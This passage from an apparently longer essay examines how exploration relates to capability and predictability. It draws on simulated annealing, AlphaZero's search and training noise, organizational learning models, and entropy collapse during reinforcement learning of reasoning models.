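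| Schedule | Tour held at the end | Best tour seen |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for the final tour (cools steadily) | 2.4% longer | 1.7% longer |
| Designed for the best tour seen (warms almost throughout) | 10.6% longer | 0.7% longer |

The program ends the warming schedule on a poor tour, but it has usually found an excellent one by then. This is probably because the easy improvements come early, and after that only a higher temperature can get the program out of the local minimum it has reached. Because the program stores its best tour, it can move to worse ones without losing it.

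The advantage of warming on the tiny six-city problem shrank on a larger one. Boese and Kahng also trained a small neural network to recognize buried nylon and wood targets from microwave readings, running each schedule 50 times for 16,384 steps. The best schedule cooled from 0.009 to 0.0045 and had an average error of 0.184. Cooling from 0.009 to zero gave an average error of 0.231, and holding the temperature at 0.009 gave 0.198. These differences are modest, since results for a single schedule typically varied by about 0.07 from run to run. Staying in a suitable temperature range mattered more than whether the temperature rose or fell.

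This finding changes how Hajek's theorem applies to an agent that can remember. Boese and Kahng note that, given unlimited time, a program that keeps its best solution so far finds the optimum at any temperature that stays above zero. It never has to cool to 0.1, and the 485 million steps are needed only for the search itself to settle down. This guarantee is weak, because checking every solution in turn would also succeed eventually. But it shows that a search can keep moving between tours while its answer becomes steadier. The stored tour changes only when the program finds a shorter one, so it stops changing once the program finds the shortest.

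### How AlphaZero explores

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. A neural network then estimates who is winning there and which moves look promising, and the program uses the estimate to update its averages for every move along the line. At each position on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

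score = Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that took this move. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, like the one in UCB, but scaled by P. An untried move with a P near zero gets only a small bonus, so the search is less likely to explore it.

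C sets the weight of exploration. In the pseudocode published with the paper, a copy of which erenon (2018) posted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, it is

C = log((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25.

It therefore rises as the search goes on, from about 1.29 after 800 simulations to about 3.06 after 100,000. *Chess AI* (2021) describes this as exploration that increases as the search progresses. On the face of it, premise 1 is built into AlphaZero, which gives more weight to exploring when it has more computation.

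However, the rest of the bonus matters too. Suppose a position has only two moves, which win with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the network initially rates them as equally likely choices. In a long search, the simulations divide between the moves in such a way that their scores stay roughly equal, a property that *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses to interpret the search. Solving for that division, with the values of the moves held fixed, gives these figures:

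| Simulations | C | Simulations of the worse move | Share of all simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.29 | about 143 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 3.06 | about 4,600 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.20 | about 25,000 | 2.5% |

As with the Lai–Robbins bound, exploration grows in total but shrinks as a share. The rising coefficient increases that share, which at 100,000 simulations would be 1.9 percent instead of 4.6 if C were fixed at 1.25. But nobody has shown that AlphaZero's strength depends on it. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, used a constant coefficient and was already far stronger than any human player. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), from a university course, notes that DeepMind gave the two constants without supporting experiments and never explained why it changed the formula.

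Comparisons between programs give mixed evidence on whether stronger ones explore more. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that AlphaGo explored considerably more in its search than earlier Go programs, all of which were weaker. But in chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time and so examined roughly one ten-thousandth as many positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that its network made up for the smaller search by letting it concentrate on the most promising lines.

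Very little of this search is random, despite the name Monte Carlo tree search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol evaluated positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end with a simple, partly random policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and relied on its network. The selection rule involves no chance, so most of AlphaZero's exploration is directed. Its designers add a modest amount of noise during training.

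### Noise in training and greedy play in matches

The designers add noise because AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero learn from their own games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that in each round of training, the best current version of AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, and a new network learned from the results. Without any randomness in the search or the choice of moves, all 25,000 games would have been identical.

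AlphaGo Zero varied its games in two main ways. For the first 30 moves of a practice game, it picked each move at random, with a probability proportional to

n^(1/τ),

where n is the number of simulations that took the move and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, the setting for those opening moves, the probabilities match the shares of the simulations. After 800 simulations in the two-move example, the program would play the worse move 18 percent of the time. At τ = 0.5 it would do so 4.5 percent of the time, and as τ approaches zero it would always play the move with the most simulations. AlphaGo Zero switched to this last setting after move 30.

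The other method, which AlphaGo Zero used throughout each practice game, changes which moves the program considers. At the start of each search, it mixes the network's probabilities for the current position with random numbers, known as Dirichlet noise, which make up a quarter of the result and tend to fall heavily on a few moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 percent, and the move receives 20 percent of the noise. Its probability for this search rises to about 5 percent. The search then tries the move and soon shifts to others if the results are bad. The noise can bring up a good move that the network rated too low, while the search guards against most of the bad moves that the noise brings up. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scaled the noise to the number of legal moves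 in each game.

In matches, the program stops choosing moves by chance. To compare two versions of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues had each always take the move with the most simulations, "to give the strongest possible play". AlphaZero chose its match moves the same way, and the 2017 paper describes the Dirichlet noise only as part of training.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, but in the 1,000-game match it had three hours per game plus 15 seconds for every move. Those 15 seconds alone are enough to search about 900,000 positions, at which point C is about 5.1. The program therefore explored far more inside its search during matches than during training, yet its moves were less random. This is a counterexample to premise 2, that exploring more makes an agent's actions less predictable, at least if "predictable" refers to chance in the agent's choices. An opponent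 who knew less than AlphaZero could still find its moves very surprising.

Silver and colleagues also played AlphaZero against a version of Stockfish with a strong book of prepared openings. The book always gave the same replies, so the researchers slightly randomized AlphaZero's opening moves to keep the two programs from repeating games. AlphaZero still won by a large margin, but the randomization weakened it a little and led to more losses.

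The benefit of search itself is much larger. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, always playing the most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search, the program evaluated thousands of inferior moves that the network alone would never have evaluated, and it was far more likely to win, so an observer could predict the results of its games with more confidence.

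Randomness during training did not make the results erratic either. Each run of AlphaZero started with random network weights and learned from partly random games, yet Silver and colleagues report that all their independent runs reached similar strength. The practice games were complete games, but even AlphaZero's deliberate blunders count as internal search under the earlier distinction, because they took place inside a simulator, where a loss harmed nobody.

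Always playing the top move works well in chess and Go partly because both players can see the whole board. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always made the same choice would lose to anyone who noticed. An agent may therefore have a good reason to act at random when an adversary can exploit its habits, however much it has searched.

### When more search does not steady the action

AlphaZero had the unusual advantage of knowing the rules perfectly, so when it simulated a knight move, the resulting position was exactly the one that would arise on the board. A company setting a price or a robot picking up an unfamiliar object has no such simulator, so it must learn partly from real trials, as in a bandit problem, or search in a model that may be wrong. Language models that try out ideas in written reasoning often do the latter.

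More search can make things worse when the agent's model is wrong. Suppose an agent compares 10 equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 1.5 better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the exaggeration grows to about 3.2. If the errors differ on each run, the winning plan can differ too. The best-so-far method avoids these errors in the traveling salesman problem only because the program can measure every tour exactly.

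AlphaZero's evaluations also contain errors, since its network only estimates who is winning. The 2017 paper argues that averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors, whereas Stockfish's search passes the largest ones up to the final decision. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If the network overrates a whole type of position, more simulations will make the program more confident in the same mistake. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the environment changes after training. An agent that keeps planning as if nothing had changed may be predictable but unsafe, because it consistently repeats a bad action.

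The steadying effect also depends on letting the search run long enough. Silver and colleagues show the state of one AlphaZero search at intervals from 100 to 1,000,000 simulations. The program considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually played d5, so stopping the search early could have produced a different move. When a program searches for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of simulations, a busy computer can reduce the number of simulations on some runs and not on others.

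Short searches also give a poor summary of what the program has learned. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets AlphaZero's search as approximately solving a trade-off between choosing moves with high values and staying close to the network's original probabilities. The simulation counts match the exact solution when there are enough simulations, but they can be far from it when there are few, because each move can only get a whole number of simulations and many get none. The paper proposes calculating the solution directly from the estimated values and choosing moves according to that.

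When two moves are nearly equal, the program's choice can vary between runs, even with a long search and a perfect simulator. If the two moves in the earlier example won with probabilities of 0.600 and 0.599, they would receive about 404 and 396 of 800 simulations. The program would change its move if just five of the first move's simulations went to the second move instead. After 100,000 simulations the split would be about 52,600 to 47,400, which would make the choice more stable, but only if the estimates were accurate to better than a tenth of a percentage point.

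In chess this hardly matters, because two moves with nearly the same chance of winning lead to nearly the same result. But it can matter a great deal when the agent's score leaves something out. For example, a coding agent may find two repairs that pass every test, one of which also changes a file format that other programs rely on. The agent scores both repairs the same, so the user may get either one.

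## Organizations: why success tends to reduce exploration

A programmer controls how much a search program explores by setting a temperature or an exploration bonus, but exploration in a company or research laboratory depends on budgets, training, hiring and what people have concluded from past results. Most theory about organizations counts against premise 1, that stronger agents must explore more. Organizations tend to explore less as they get better at their work, and they may cut back too far.

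### March's model of shared beliefs

Much of this research starts from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). James March, an organization theorist, used "exploration" more loosely than bandit theorists do, to mean anything that adds variety, including play and risk taking. In his first model, the variety is in people's beliefs.

The model has a hidden reality of 30 facts, each randomly set to +1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members has a belief about every fact, recorded as +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs also start out random, so on average members begin with as many false beliefs as true ones. The organization also has a code, which represents its rules, procedures and training and starts at 0 on every fact.

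In each period, a member who disagrees with a belief in the code adopts that belief with probability p₁. The code also changes each period, but only in response to members who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these members disagree with the code than agree with it about a fact, the code keeps its old belief with probability (1 − p₂)^k. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, it changes 87.5 percent of the time. Nobody in the model checks a belief against reality, so all improvement comes from copying people who happen to know more.

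Eventually everyone agrees with the code, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. March ran each setting 80 times and found that the organization's final beliefs were most accurate when the code adapted quickly and the members slowly. Members who conform quickly give up many errors, but also true beliefs that the code has not yet absorbed. A mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow ones (p₁ = 0.1) also did better than a workforce whose members all learned at the mixture's average rate. Slow learners produced most of this gain, but fast learners got most of the benefit, so members had no personal incentive to learn slowly.

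Replacing people can have the same effect as slow learning. Newcomers in the model know less on average than the people they replace, but their beliefs are more varied. A moderate amount of turnover improved the code when members learned fast, but turnover only made it worse when they learned slowly.

Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, beliefs converged and stayed the same while the facts changed, until the code was no more accurate than chance. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

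### How well the model holds up

Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's published description, ran each setting 10,000 times, and got the same pattern. The main result reversed when they replaced 15 percent of each member's starting beliefs with false ones, which left about 28 percent true and 43 percent false. An organization with mostly fast learners now did better than one with mostly slow learners, although both ended up right about less than 40 percent of the facts, compared with more than 70 percent before. The code had picked up so many errors in the first two periods that it held false beliefs about roughly 84 percent of the facts and true beliefs about only 7 percent. The members then learned those errors from the code, so variety helps only if it includes enough true beliefs to copy.

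The exact numbers in March's article are less reliable than the pattern. Chanda and colleagues later obtained his program and found steps that the article does not describe. They attribute the small differences between their numbers and his to these steps. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, also report mismatches between the text and the program. They recommend first rebuilding a model from its description and consulting the original program only to explain differences.

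An experiment with people supports the idea that sharing information too freely can hurt. In *A Social Interpolation model of group problem-solving*, Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez describe a 2008 study in which groups of 5 to 19 people guessed numbers from 0 to 100 for 15 rounds, and each number had a hidden payoff. When the payoffs formed a single broad hill, groups did best if everyone could see everyone else's results. When the highest payoff was on a narrow spike away from the hill, groups did best if each person saw only two neighbors' results. Players also changed their guesses less when they were doing relatively well, so success reduced exploration in individuals too.

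### Traps that come with competence

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a "competency trap", in which an organization does well with an inferior procedure, keeps using it, and so never practices a better one enough to make it worth using. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as familiar examples.

The trap follows from the learning curves that researchers have measured in factories since the 1930s. In aircraft production, the labor cost of the nth airframe is roughly

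C₁ · n^(−a),

where C₁ is the cost of the first one and a is a constant. Suppose a = 0.32, so that doubling the number of units ever made reduces the cost by about 20 percent. If a factory's first unit cost 100, its thousandth costs about 11. Now suppose a new method would be 40 percent cheaper at every level of experience. Its first unit still costs 60, and the factory has to make about 200 units before the new method matches the old one's 11. A manager who compared them after 50 units would see a cost of 17 against 11, and might well go back to the old method. A factory with ten times as much experience would have to make about 2,000 units with the new method before it broke even. Competence thus raises the cost of exploring, even when the alternative is better.

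Levitt and March note that a trap is less likely if the new procedure is much better, or if people learn it quickly. Choosing quickly between procedures makes a trap more likely, because the organization commits before it has practiced the alternatives.

The hot stove effect can trap a firm even without practice or skill. Its name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and avoided cold ones ever after. Suppose a firm drops any new supplier as soon as its late deliveries outnumber its punctual ones. The firm will eventually, and rightly, drop every supplier that is punctual 40 percent of the time, but early bad luck will also lead it to drop two-thirds of those that are punctual 60 percent of the time. Once it has dropped a supplier, it gets no more evidence that could correct its opinion, whereas it keeps ordering from a supplier it overrates and so discovers the mistake.

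*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that this biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk or change. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias, but it also means sticking with bad options for longer. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if learners only choose a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. The bias also affects Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and most of them end up underestimating an option's value.

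Artificial agents have the same problem. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, simulated a softmax agent with ten options, each of which paid +1 or −1. After 5,000 rounds at a temperature so low that it nearly always took the option that looked best, the agent had tried 89 percent of the options fewer than 15 times. It earned an average of 0.49 per round, compared with 0.61 at a temperature that made it explore more.

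Managers can also reduce exploration on purpose through process management, which standardizes how people work and removes variation from the results. March argues that standardization makes performance more reliable, and Levinthal and March add in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) that experienced, well-trained groups produce fewer surprises. But routines that prevent bad departures from normal practice can also prevent useful ones. Some researchers, including Mary Benner and Michael Tushman in a 2003 paper on process management, therefore recommend that firms put exploration and exploitation in separate, loosely connected units.

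Competition can reduce exploration further. Levinthal and March point out that a firm that explores bears all the losses from its failures, while its rivals can copy whatever succeeds. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the others to explore.

### Slack, targets and failure

Successful organizations also have a reason to explore more. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March linked search to targets and to slack, the money and staff time an organization has beyond what it needs to keep running. An organization searches harder when its best known option falls short of its target, and less when that option is just above it. But a firm with plenty of slack can also do what researchers call slack search, taking on projects that no current problem justifies.

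Levinthal and March combine the two effects, drawing on studies of how people take risks. Below the target, people take more risks the further they fall, until their survival is in doubt and they become cautious. Above the target, risk taking rises slowly with success. Exploration should therefore be highest among organizations that are failing but not about to collapse, and among those far ahead of their targets. It should be lowest among modestly successful organizations, which are the usual case because organizations tend to raise their targets as they improve.

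Slack search is the best support for premise 1 in this literature, but it depends more on spare resources than on skill. A mediocre firm can fund it with monopoly profits, but even a skilled firm can't do it without spare money. For an artificial agent, the nearest equivalent to spare resources is a larger budget for computation or trials.

Heavy exploration can also be a sign of weakness. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization drops one new idea after another because none works immediately. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practiced them. The organization is also slow to lower its expectations, so it never stays with one idea long enough for it to succeed, and it would look erratic to an outsider.

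Success can also lead to risk-taking that observers mistake for exploration. Firms promote people whose projects went well, some of whom were merely lucky, and these managers tend to underestimate the risks they take. They may therefore choose a dangerous course because they believe it is the best one. They are then exploiting a mistaken belief, which can be riskier than a deliberate trial because nobody prepares for it to fail.

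### Finishing first among many rivals

March's article separately argues that variance in performance matters in contests. An organization that only has to do well on average should want a high mean, but one that has to beat every rival should also want the chance of an exceptional result that variance provides.

Suppose each firm's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. An ordinary firm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A careful firm has learned to perform better on average and more consistently, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A bold firm does worse on average, with a mean of −0.5, but has a standard deviation of 1.5. The table gives each firm's chance of finishing first when all its rivals are ordinary.

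| Firm | 1 rival | 9 rivals | 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Careful | 67% | 9.9% | 0.06% |
| Bold | 39% | 10.9% | 2.7% |

The careful firm is the most likely of the three to beat a single rival, but it almost never beats 99 rivals at once. The best of 99 ordinary firms usually scores about 2.5. To match that, the careful firm would have to score four of its own standard deviations above its mean, while the bold firm would need only two of its own. But the bold firm also comes last among the 100 about 10 percent of the time.

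When the prize depends on rank, competitors are under pressure to produce unpredictable results, especially the weak ones. March argues that competitors with low average ability will gamble if they can, and that this may force stronger rivals to gamble as well. The stronger organizations then take risks because of how the prize is awarded, and they might be very steady if customers paid for average quality.

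### When the environment keeps changing

Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, found in a bandit model that a changing market does not always call for more exploration, though managers often assume it does. This is because whatever the organization learns next may soon be out of date too, as with the drifting payoffs in bandit theory.

In their model, an organization chooses among ten options with different chances of success. Each round has a fixed probability of a shock, after which each option has an even chance of getting a new, randomly drawn success rate. The organization chooses by softmax, so a higher temperature means more exploration. The temperature that performed best over 500 rounds rose and then fell as shocks became more frequent.

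LiCalzi and Marchiori repeated the analysis and extended it to 5,000 rounds. Over that period, the rise disappeared among environments that changed at all, and the best temperature fell as shocks became more frequent. But a lower temperature doesn't necessarily mean that the agent switches between options less often, because frequent shocks make its estimates of the options more alike, and softmax then switches more at any given temperature.

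They also found that an agent's performance depends heavily on how it forgets. Posen and Levinthal's agent averages all its past results, including those from before the last shock. Its long-run reward was about 0.2 per round when shocks came only once in 200 rounds on average, and it did no better than random choice when shocks were most frequent. LiCalzi and Marchiori's improved agent compares the older and newer halves of an option's record. The more they differ, the more likely it is to discard the older half, and when it does, it also gives neglected options a fresh start. This agent did much better in every changing environment they tried. An agent that seems to need more exploration may therefore just need to stop relying on old evidence.

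### A field study of research laboratories

Field evidence is harder to get because researchers can rarely see an organization's individual choices. They often rely on proxies, such as a firm's patents or the wording of its reports, and these can change for reasons unrelated to exploration. For example, a firm may file more patents because it has hired more lawyers.

*Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) avoided this problem by studying laboratories that worked out protein structures under a $1.3 billion US government program. The data cover nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins between 2000 and 2015. About 98 percent failed. Zhuo treated each protein as an arm of a bandit and asked which decision rule best explained the labs' daily choices.

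A version of the upper confidence bound rule, with an exploration bonus that shrank over time, fitted best in every lab, ahead of greedy choice, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. Zhuo estimated the rule from earlier decisions and used it to predict later ones. The rule assigned a probability of 73 to 87 percent to the trials the labs went on to run, and less than 1 percent to those they did not. The labs explored a great deal, yet an observer who knew their rule could predict most of what they would do next. This is strong evidence against premise 2, the claim that exploring more makes actions less predictable, at least for directed exploration.

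In simulations, greedy rules did worse than rules that explored in every lab. One large lab could have increased its total reward by up to 28 percent with a simpler plan that explores for a fixed period and then commits to the best options. Knowing every project's prospects in advance would have nearly doubled the labs' rewards. But Zhuo studied only a few labs and did not model how they drew up their lists of candidate proteins, where much of the creative exploration may happen. The study also doesn't show whether better labs explored more than weaker ones.

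### What carries over to artificial agents

The hot stove effect applies to search-based agents almost unchanged, because it requires only a learner that stops sampling options that have given poor results. It is easier to correct in a program, where a designer can add an exploration bonus, than in a firm whose managers remember an expensive failure.

Competency traps apply only to agents that improve with practice. A language model with fixed weights does not get better at using a tool just by using it, so its old method does not keep getting easier to use. But if the agent saves notes on what worked and reads them before each new task, it could come to favor a familiar method in much the same way.

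March's results about slow learners and turnover depend on having many members with separate beliefs. A single agent has no other members whose unusual beliefs might turn out to be right. Fifty copies of one model that start with the same beliefs would not help much either, since the fiftieth copy could add little to a shared record that the first had not already added. A team of differently trained models would be closer to March's organization, and could lose its variety in the same way if its members adopted a shared record too quickly.

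Firms also face selection. Those that take risks and fail often disappear, so a survey of successful firms will include too many that took risks and got lucky, which makes risk-taking look wiser than it was. Impressions of organizations are even weaker evidence, which is a reason for caution about a 2023 survey that ranked organizations by intelligence and coherence. Unlike firms, artificial agents don't go bankrupt and have no reason of their own to outperform rivals.

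However, its developer can create such a reason by running many attempts and keeping only the best. If the careful and bold firms in the table were two agents with 100 attempts each, the careful agent's best attempt would score about 1.75 on average and the bold agent's about 3.3. A developer choosing on this basis would pick the bold agent, but a user who ran it only once would usually get a worse result than the careful agent would have given.

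## What reinforcement learning does to search in reasoning models

A developer who has many attempts at a problem can keep the best one, and can also use the results to train the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Companies train reasoning models this way. These language models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The training makes their choice of words much less random, which seems to count against premise 1, that stronger agents must explore more. But the models also try, check and abandon ideas within a single answer, so they may search more there even as their answers vary less.

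### How rewarding success reduces variety

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems with checkable answers, such as a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe a typical setup. The model writes eight responses to the same problem, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. A checking program gives a response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each response then gets an advantage:

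(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If six of the eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73. Training makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every response scores the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

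Whether this lowers policy entropy depends on which responses succeed. Suppose a model starts a certain kind of problem with algebra 90 percent of the time and with a diagram 10 percent of the time, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If algebra does better and training moves the split to 95–5, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the diagram does better and the split moves to 80–20, it rises to 0.72 bits. Cui and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model in which every choice has its own adjustable score:

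change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π·A)

Here π is the probability of a choice, A is its advantage and η is the size of the training step. When the choices the model already favors also tend to succeed, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This is the usual case, because a language model's more probable responses are more often right. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems.

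A model whose outputs vary less finds fewer new solutions, so training keeps strengthening the ones it already uses, which reduces the variation further. Success reduces exploration in these models much as it does in organizations.

### A fitted law linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems, and did nothing to keep their entropy up. In every run, entropy fell steeply while accuracy rose, and then both leveled off. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A simple formula fitted the results:

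R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy averaged over tokens, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. H is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so exp(H) is the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. When H reaches zero, that number is 1 and the model has no randomness left to lose, so its accuracy can't go above b − a.

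The table shows what the formula implies for an invented model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.85.

| Policy entropy H | Effective number of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.65 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 43% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 45% |

A developer who measured an entropy of 0.05 in this model could conclude that more training of the same kind would add only about two percentage points.

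Cui and colleagues also used the formula to forecast accuracy. They fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, and its forecasts for the next 200 steps were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. An observer could therefore predict a model's later accuracy fairly precisely while the model was still choosing many of its tokens at random.

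Accuracy levels off partly because a model with little entropy writes eight similar responses, which tend to get the same score, and the model learns nothing when all the scores are the same. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a related theoretical result that the gradient driving each update is at most twice the policy entropy.

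Researchers call this rapid fall entropy collapse, and a standard algorithm still normally produced it in May 2026. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero during training, mostly within 50 steps.

### Gains without a loss of entropy

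The formula describes training without intervention, and Cui and colleagues warn that it may not be universal. They also developed two methods that slow the collapse by restraining updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for their training software, reports that the better method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 21.8 to 36.8. Across all benchmarks, the average gain over ordinary training was 6.4 points for this model and 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The ceiling therefore depends on how developers train the model.

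Jin, Gao and colleagues (November 2025) tested more directly whether a model has to lose entropy to improve, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, then added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below that level during training. The bonus grew while entropy stayed too low and shrank once it recovered. After an early dip, entropy fluctuated around its starting value, yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without the bonus.

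They also calculated the correlation between entropy and accuracy during training, which can range from −1 to 1. If models improved by losing entropy, the correlation should be strongly negative on every test. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but +0.42 on the 2024 AIME, +0.05 on the 2025 AIME and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. These figures come from one model trained only on math, and correlations within training runs can arise simply because both quantities drift over time. Still, the results are enough to reject the idea that gains in accuracy always require a loss of entropy.

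Low entropy also doesn't mean a model is more reliable. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. This made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, even though its choices became easier to predict.

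### Entropy explosion

Attempts to prevent entropy collapse can raise entropy too much. Standard algorithms limit how much a token's probability can grow in one update, usually to about 20 percent. A token at 80 percent can then rise to 96, while one at 1 percent can reach only 1.2, so rare tokens gain probability slowly even when they help. A popular fix called Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28 percent. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, September 2025) reported that this prevented collapse in Qwen3-8B but caused what the paper calls entropy explosion. Entropy surged between steps 10 and 80 and remained high and unstable, while accuracy eventually stopped improving.

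Most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages. Chen and colleagues explain that penalizing a likely token or rewarding an unlikely one spreads out the probabilities, which raises entropy, while rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one concentrates them. When training makes a likely token less likely, the probability it loses goes to other tokens, many of which may be no better. The model's choices then become more random without shifting toward any particular new idea.

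Wu and colleagues' remedy is to have the model learn only from its successes on problems it seldom solves and only from its failures on problems it usually solves. With this change, about 80 percent of the responses had no effect on training, entropy stayed within a moderate range, and accuracy kept improving.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a series of runs in which both failures appear. Verma trained an agent built on Qwen3-4B to look up documents and answer questions. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, so the effective number of choices per token fell from 1.21 to 1.07. The agent's attempts became alike and earned similar rewards, and learning stalled, although nothing crashed and the reward looked normal.

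Verma next gave the agent a fixed bonus for entropy. A small bonus did not stop the collapse, a large one made the output incoherent, and no value in between worked for a whole run. Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse. The fifth version added one of Cui and colleagues' methods. Entropy fluctuated, settled at about 0.73 and drifted slowly toward 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, as entropy drifted down, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another.

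These are one practitioner's runs with a small model, but they fit a wider pattern. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping entropy high early in training and lowering it later, as in simulated annealing. Randomness helps most while the model still has better methods to find, and less afterward. Randomness alone isn't enough, since in another of Verma's runs entropy stayed up without the covariance method but accuracy fluctuated.

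### Whether training narrows what a model can reach

A model that gives the right answer more often may still have lost the ability to solve some problems. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A. Its average pass@128 is 50 percent, compared with 96 percent for the base model.

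Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), using several Qwen2.5 models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and others. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run that they followed closely, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily declined.

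Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Picking one at random would give a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The same pattern appeared in coding, where guessing is even less plausible because a program has to pass every test.

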